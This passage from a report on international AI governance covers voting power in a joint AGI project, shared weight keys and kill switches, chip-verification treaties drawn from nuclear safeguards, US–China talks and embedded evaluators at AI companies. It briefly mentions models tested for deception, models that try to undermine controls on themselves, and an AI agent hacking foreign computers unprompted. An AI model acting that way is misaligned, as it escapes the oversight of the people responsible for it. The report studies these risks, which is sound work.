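| It stays in the total, but nobody votes with it | 52% | All eight other founders |
| Countries own all of it and vote with it | 52% | Five other founders and, in all, 14.7 points from other countries |

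In the third row, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, just over the required two thirds, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point, including New Zealand, would have a veto over AGI. MacAskill probably did not intend this. An ordinary company leaves unissued and non-voting shares out of the count, as in the first row. Under that method, the United States alone would have more than two thirds of the votes, and only the founders' test would restrain it.

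MacAskill's summary includes the founders' test, but his draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes and does not define the total. If states signed that draft and counted votes as in either of the first two rows, the United States could take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

### Why a share of the votes differs from power

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf showed that some voters in a weighted system can have votes but no power. One of his examples was the governing board of Nassau County, near New York City. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a decision needed 58 of the 115. Any two of the three largest members could pass a decision, and the other three could never change the result, even though one of them held 18 per cent of the votes.

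To calculate what is now called the Banzhaf index, one lists every combination of members that could pass a decision. A member is critical to a combination if the decision would fail without it. Member *i*'s index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, *c*ᵢ, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members, Σ*c*ⱼ. In Nassau County, each of the three large members had an index of one third, and the others had zero.

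Suppose only the nine founders of MacAskill's project have votes, as in the first row of the table above. Only the United States is ever critical to an ordinary decision, so its index is 100 per cent. A major decision needs the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. There are 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 ways to choose five, six, seven or eight of them, and the United States is critical in all 93. Each other founder is critical only when exactly four of the remaining seven join it, which can happen in 35 ways. The total number of critical votes is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373, so the American index is 93/373, or about 25 per cent, and each other founder's is 35/373, or about 9 per cent.

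| | US share of votes | US index | Average share of another founder | Index of another founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 77.6% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Major decisions | 77.6% | 24.9% | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| Major decisions, if unused equity stays in the total | 52% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 11.1% |

A small investor could therefore have no influence over the project's daily work but considerable influence over its most important decisions. A rule listing the major decisions would matter more to New Zealand than another percentage point of equity. In Intelsat after 1973, the chairman decided which matters were important enough to need the higher majority, and two thirds of the votes could overrule him. MacAskill's draft lists major decisions but names nobody to settle disputes about the list.

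The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together. If the four other Five Eyes countries always followed the United States, it would need only one more founder to get its way. If the eight voted as a bloc, there would in effect be two voters, each with an index of 50 per cent. European governments negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat to increase their bargaining power, and MacAskill advises America's partners to form a coalition before they approach Washington.

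### Whether the partners could restrain the host

Votes are of little use if the country that hosts the data centres ignores them. Half of the data centres in MacAskill's proposal would be in the United States, and he worries that its government might seize them once the project had built AGI. He wants to encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that six would have to agree to decrypt them. As with any split secret, this would protect the model only in storage, and half of the chips that ran it would be in the United States.

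The United States could also train a new model, especially if it had the engineers and the code. If the original training run took four months on all the project's chips, a similar run would take about eight months on half of them. That is less than the year of warning the Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on.

The United States might also reject the six-of-nine rule for weights. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt the model and run it on the other half of the chips, even though the voting rules would not let them pass so much as a budget without American consent. The United States would probably insist that its own part always be required, which would remove the partners' best response to a seizure.

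MacAskill also wants the leaders of all the founding countries to have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If a switch works by sending a stop signal, soldiers can defeat it by cutting the cable. Bostrom describes a better design, in which each of *M* countries regularly sends a signed message and the data centres run only while at least *N* messages arrive, so cutting the cable would stop them too. With nine countries and *N* set at four, any six could shut down the data centres by withholding their messages, but five could not.

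Still, a government that occupied the building could replace the equipment that checks the messages. This would be harder if the check were inside each chip, but most advanced AI chips are American designs. The partners would also have to be willing to stop a system that their own hospitals and banks might depend on by then. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse any foreign switches. He mentions a milder alternative in which each founder owns some chips and can destroy only its own.

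Placing data centres in several countries protects the partners more reliably, because the United States could not seize one in Japan without attacking Japan. But each of the other eight founders would have only about 6 per cent of the computing power, so they would have to act together, and do so before the American half of the project produced something much better than theirs.

Bostrom's companies would also have legal and political protection. Governments would promise not to nationalise them, perhaps by treaty, and rich and powerful American shareholders would oppose a seizure. But a government can control a company without owning it, as the American export controls on Fable 5 showed. Foreign shareholders would then keep their claim on the company's profits but might lose access to its best products and most of their influence over it. Bostrom accepts that the host country could stop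 a company from developing or selling a model. He claims only that foreigners would do better under his plan than under a purely American project.

Together these measures would make a seizure slower, more visible and more expensive. They could deter a government that still had reason to fear its partners' response, but probably not one that already controlled a superintelligence.

### Exclusion, delay and concentrated power

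The nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have about 9 per cent of the world's population. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's population, would get about 1 per cent of the equity from the portion reserved for countries in good standing. MacAskill calls the arrangement unjust to most of the world but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, all but two countries would start without a vote, and countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips.

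Bostrom argues that shares would spread ownership more widely than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project that belonged equally to all Americans would score 0.96. The difference is small, and people with no savings would own nothing under either. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

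Joint decisions can also be slow. Forethought cites a survey in which about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations tended to rate the organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. MacAskill's plan avoids much of this delay by letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone, but this is also its main weakness as a check on American power. Scher and colleagues want development to stop, so delay matters less in their plan, except when the council must respond to a new danger.

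A joint project could also become too powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project's governing board could gain a large enough advantage to dominate the world unless others stopped it. Nine governments are less likely than one to set up a dictatorship, but they might agree to keep all other countries weak. MacAskill would have the members promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but outsiders could not enforce that promise. Scher and colleagues argue that their ban is safer in this respect because nobody would have a superintelligence to misuse. The ban would, however, give governments new powers to monitor chips and researchers.

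### Why the leader might refuse

Intelsat needed ground stations in other countries. Urenco let three governments share the cost of a difficult technology, and no European country could easily have paid for CERN's accelerators alone. AI also depends on several countries, especially on the Dutch and Taiwanese chip industries. Belfield thinks allies could use this dependence to bargain for a place in an American project, or threaten to start their own with European energy and British and Canadian researchers. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, so he doubts they would carry out such a threat.

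MacAskill adds that partners would share the cost, guarantee the supply of chips and help recruit researchers who would not work on a purely American project. These benefits are modest for the United States, whose companies already lead and have so far raised the money themselves. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

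MacAskill expects the American government to be more willing to agree to his terms because it would give up little under them. Refusing would be riskier if all sides believed that superintelligence was close, because other countries might then cut off America's chip supplies or even attack its data centres. MacAskill thinks it more likely that American leaders will see AI as a very important invention, like electricity. In that case the threats would be less believable, and the main reason to want partners would be their money.

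## Checking compliance and answering violations

States that accept a common limit need to know whether others are keeping to it. Nuclear energy has the longest record of such checks. Inspectors have usually been good at accounting for what a government declares and much worse at finding what it hides. Even when inspectors have caught a violation, governments have often struggled to agree on a response.

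### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Each party without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material. The government begins by declaring what material it has, where the material is and how each plant works.

Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a warehouse does. They add deliveries to the opening stock, then subtract what has left and what remains. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error.

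Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera shows nobody has touched it, its contents should not have changed. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, and it monitors over 700 declared facilities. During a visit, inspectors compare the accounts with the stock, check the seals and measure a sample of the items.

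The agency's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency aims to detect a diversion sooner if the material would need less work before it could be used in a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Standard time for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
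| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some critics think these quantities are too large, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA estimates that a government could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month detection goal and still be too late to prevent a first bomb. Safeguards work mainly by making a government expect that others will discover a violation.

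### What a sample can catch

If someone has emptied *k* items in a large store and inspectors check a random fraction *f* of the items, the chance that they find at least one empty item is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If they check 20 per cent of the items, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding a single empty item, and about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one if ten are empty. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single empty item, they would have to check 90 per cent of the store.

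A government that wanted 8 kg of plutonium would do best to take it all from one container, if any held that much. Inspectors can respond by checking the largest containers every time and sampling the rest. The government could instead take a few grams from each of many containers. Inspectors would then almost certainly check some of those containers, but they might not notice the loss. To catch both methods, they do quick checks on many containers and precise measurements on a few.

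Accounting is weakest at large plants. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its operators can measure this to within 1 per cent. The error could be as large as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not reveal the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

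### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it declared. During the 1980s Iraq also built a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, the same site the inspectors visited. They had no general right to look inside other buildings there. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they uncovered the programme. They also learned that in 1990 Iraq had started a rushed plan to take highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb between inspections.

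The IAEA responded by testing dust for traces of undeclared work and, in 1997, by offering states an Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and allow inspectors into more places at short notice. More than 140 states have accepted it, but a state can refuse.

In North Korea, inspectors caught the violation early. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite images showed two sites where it might have hidden the waste. When the agency demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants under inspection, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed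 in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006, after outsiders exposed its secret enrichment sites. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stockpile to 300 kg, and admitted inspectors to the workshops where it made centrifuges. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022.

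On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the attacks. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The bombing damaged the plants, but Iran then restricted inspections. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months, though it aims to do so every month. In September 2026 the White House said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

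One proposal in the 2025 negotiations between the United States and Iran was a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours. Foreign staff would see the plant's daily work, and a guaranteed supply of fuel would remove the main civilian reason for a national plant. But the negotiators disagreed about where to put it. Iran insisted on its own territory, where it could seize the plant, a danger the Acheson-Lilienthal report had raised. If the plant were abroad, Iran would depend on its neighbours for fuel. Iran already knows how to build centrifuges, so wherever the shared plant was, inspectors would have to keep looking for secret ones.

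### Counting chips

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 applies similar methods to AI chips. It would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 at the time. Within 120 days, each country would move its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

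Developers who wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, would have to show inspectors their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training currently requires much faster connections than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

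Sampling works well for detecting illegal training, because such training needs many chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its operator misuses 1,000 of them. Inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided they could tell what a chip was doing.

Random checks cannot find chips that nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably easy with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's upper limit on training. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters, on the generous assumption that these run just as efficiently.

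| Hidden H100 chips | How hard they are to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks, before most inspectors would find the cluster. This might do little harm at first, because the limit is far below the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, after three years the same cluster could train a model as capable as one from those runs in about six weeks.

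To prevent this, the draft treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors cannot physically check or secure ideas, so governments would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This makes monitoring more manageable, but governments would be watching people because of what they know.

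Inspection could also reveal trade secrets and military work. Moving chips into declared sites would show rivals where to bomb. The Soviet Union had a similar fear about inspection in 1946. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in a few places, because other countries could disable them more easily. A government that feared an attack might refuse to gather them for the same reason.

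### What already works

Several of these methods are in use. Satellites track data centres, but the other methods are used mostly for other purposes. Inspectors have used seals and cameras at nuclear sites for decades, and American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile factories under a 1987 treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

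Chips that report on themselves are less reliable. In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed that it had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location from how long its messages take to reach the company's servers. Recent NVIDIA chips can also produce signed evidence of their hardware and settings. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge this evidence with equipment costing less than $1,000. That matters more to a state checking a rival that owns the building where the chips are kept than to a bank renting chips from a company it trusts.

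Methods for proving what a training run did are at an earlier stage. In 2023 the computer scientists Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud showed, using small language models, how a developer could prove which data it had trained on. Nobody had publicly demonstrated such a proof for a frontier training run at a site whose owner was trying to cheat.

Chips that block forbidden training even when a government tampers with them still exist only as designs. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist a state that fears being caught. They knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so their treaty begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that even an American government project to build AGI should fund verification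 work. If the project then proved too dangerous to continue, the government would have a way to check that others had stopped too.

### The official US–China talks

By late November 2026, the United States and China had not agreed on any AI limit that inspectors could check. Their agreements were mostly about keeping people in charge of weapons and warning each other of accidents. In November 2024, they agreed not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*). In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

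On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

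VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even inspectors would struggle to verify such a promise, because they could see that an officer had to press a button but not whether the officer had thought before pressing it. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had said what these would be or when negotiations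 would happen.

The incident channel is more concrete, but it depends on arrangements inside each country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. They would probably also need technical staff for the job. An obvious candidate for notification is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without being told to.

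Information can also move slowly within a government. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Each government chooses what to report through a warning channel, so the channel does not verify anything. It could still prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the current relationship allows.

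### Lost benefits and graduated sanctions

The mildest answer to a violation is to stop supplying whatever the violator gained by joining. Under the draft treaty, only members could own or make AI chips in large quantities, and a country outside it would lose access to them. Withholding supplies requires no force, and suppliers can resume deliveries if the violator complies or the accusation proves wrong.

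Lost benefits matter less to a country that can make the goods itself. Trump said in November 2026 that China would make its own chips if the United States did not sell it any, according to KJZZ. TechRadar reported that China was then buying few of the H200 chips it could import under American licence, and that Bessent attributed this to its efforts to build its own industry, though he thought it was many years behind. Suppliers also have to provide the benefits they promised. Work on the reactors promised to North Korea ran years late, and Iran lost much of the trade it had expected when the United States left the 2015 agreement.

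Graduated sanctions begin with a small penalty and increase if the violation continues, as in the successful communities that Elinor Ostrom studied. A small first penalty does limited harm if the accusation is mistaken, and the prospect of larger ones gives the violator a reason to stop. Sanctions on Iran grew from restrictions on nuclear trade in 2006 to a European oil embargo in 2012, and the pressure probably helped produce the 2015 agreement.

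But gradual penalties also give a determined violator time. The Security Council has sanctioned North Korea repeatedly since 2006, and the country has continued to build weapons while its people have suffered much of the harm from the sanctions. Any of the five permanent members can usually veto a new penalty. The 2015 agreement with Iran prevented vetoes from blocking the return of sanctions. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which weakened their effect.

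For AI, the speed of a violation matters most. Sanctions that take years to have an effect would do little to stop a training run that takes four months. They would work better against slower preparations, such as building a secret chip factory.

### Sabotage and the danger of a false alarm

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state that feared domination by a rival's superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps with a cyberattack and, if that failed, by bombing data centres. Because each state would expect this, they argued, none would race ahead alone. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

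Supporters can point out that MAIM does not require a treaty or trust, and that advanced AI depends on large data centres, which are easy to find and fragile. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, with China as the threatened state and the United States as the leader. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that MAIM could fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not.

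A central weakness is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, whereas AI research speeds up gradually, so the leader could keep adding chips without crossing an obvious line. Delaney notes the reply that vague threats also deter. NATO does not say which incursion would lead it to shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. China could also begin with minor sabotage and escalate slowly, which would show the Americans how serious it was. But it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American leaders might mistake a real threat for another bluff.

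China might also misjudge how its own attack would look. The data centres that train models may also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so an attack that China meant as limited could seem like the start of a war. Supporters of MAIM could reduce this danger by urging companies to build data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure. Delaney adds that they might want to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and sabotage it without missiles. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and spies to steal the models.

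Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. None of these countries could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States could.

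Even a reliable spy service's alarms would often be false if secret projects were rare. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival is running one this year. The spies would detect a real project 90 per cent of the time, but would report one 5 per cent of the time when none existed. When they raise an alarm, the probability that the project is real is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent. A state that sabotaged its rival at that point would be wrong more than five times out of six. Suppose instead that it first sent inspectors who were as accurate as the spies and whose errors were independent of theirs. If the inspectors also reported a project, the probability that it was real would rise to about 77 per cent.

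Verification can therefore make threats of sabotage less dangerous, and Delaney thinks a standoff would be stable only if each side could check the other. But verification helps only if governments wait for the inspectors' findings and believe them. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later and found no such programme.

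## Giving outsiders power inside companies and governments

As long as no treaty limits AI, any check on a dangerous project has to come from the country where the project is based. Managers and officials can give some of their control to outsiders, meaning people who do not answer to them, or a law can force them to. The table lists the main ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | What the outsider can block | Who can remove the outsider |
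|---|---|---|---|
| Published decisions | Whatever the company chooses, or the law requires it, to publish | Nothing | Nobody, since anyone can read them |
| Outside audit | Evidence from the company, often after the decision | Nothing, though an auditor can refuse to endorse a claim | Usually the company, which hires the auditor |
| Evaluators inside the company | Some or most of what employees see, while the work is going on | Nothing, unless a contract says otherwise | The company, by ending the agreement |
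| A board or trust | What managers report and what it demands from them | Almost any decision, if it is willing to dismiss managers | Depends on the company's charter |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand | What the law lets it stop | The government, the legislature or the courts |

OpenAI's published *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote it to comply with laws in California and the European Union. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, California can penalise the company for breaking it. But a company that must keep its published promises has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's older safety framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and it covers models that only employees use. The newer framework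 lacks the commitment to stop and applies mainly to models released to others.

An auditor checks a company's claims against the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few responses and poorly framed questions. METR could publish this criticism, but it could not stop Anthropic from acting on the report.

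### Boards and trusts

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later created a for-profit business to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the business and had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not need anyone's permission to do this, but Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

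The board had the legal authority, but the employees knew how to build the models and could take that knowledge to Microsoft. The directors had also told them very little about the reasons for the dismissal. A board that wants to use this authority needs a successor the employees will work for and evidence it can show them.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing the change. The directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also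 require safety measures, including stopping a model's release.

The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at a 2026 trial that it had twice formally asked for a delay and had met no resistance. Its requests for more information had delayed other models too. But Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to name a second such director within a year and had not done so after ten months. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own oversight staff.

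Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Under the original design, they elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, but the directors they elect could. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust can restrain shareholders unless nearly all of them agree. If employees sided with the chief executive, the trustees would also face the threat of mass resignation that defeated OpenAI's board.

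### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could do serious harm inside a company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot learn just by testing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore promised in September 2026 to admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.

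Anthropic has mostly kept this promise with one evaluator. It announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had begun work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team has company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports and can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less power. The non-profit SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

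OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access. It can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, but the foundation's safety committee will get the full version. Transluce writes that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

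Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR has more freedom and can set its own priorities in studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

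In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

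### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, sets out four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of its board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

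The accord does not let an outsider stop anything. It has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator sees. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord may still matter, because a company that ignores a public promise is easier to criticise. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

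As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would have the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, with the power to withdraw their licences. Developers of certified models would have a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, which would give them a reason to seek certification. But if they could choose among several certifiers, they might choose the most lenient, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general noticing this and withdrawing that certifier's licence.

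### Four tests of control

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that the power to warn, audit or publish is not control. By their definition, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time, and will have to answer for it if they fail to. The paper asks companies who inside can say no, who outside can check them, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer must contain four things:

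- a named person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title;
- the date when the arrangement took or will take effect;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that nobody has.

These tests make vague assurances easy to spot. (Three of the paper's four writers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping the records they recommend.) The table applies the tests to two of the arrangements at OpenAI.

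| Test | The foundation's safety committee | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Partly met: Kolter chairs it, but it acts as a committee | Not met: OpenAI decides what to do about the findings |
| Date | Met: the restructuring took effect in October 2025 | Met: six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Number | Partly met: two formal delays, known only because of a trial | Promised: Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused |
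| Stop | Used on releases, according to Kolter; no public sign of use on internal testing | None |

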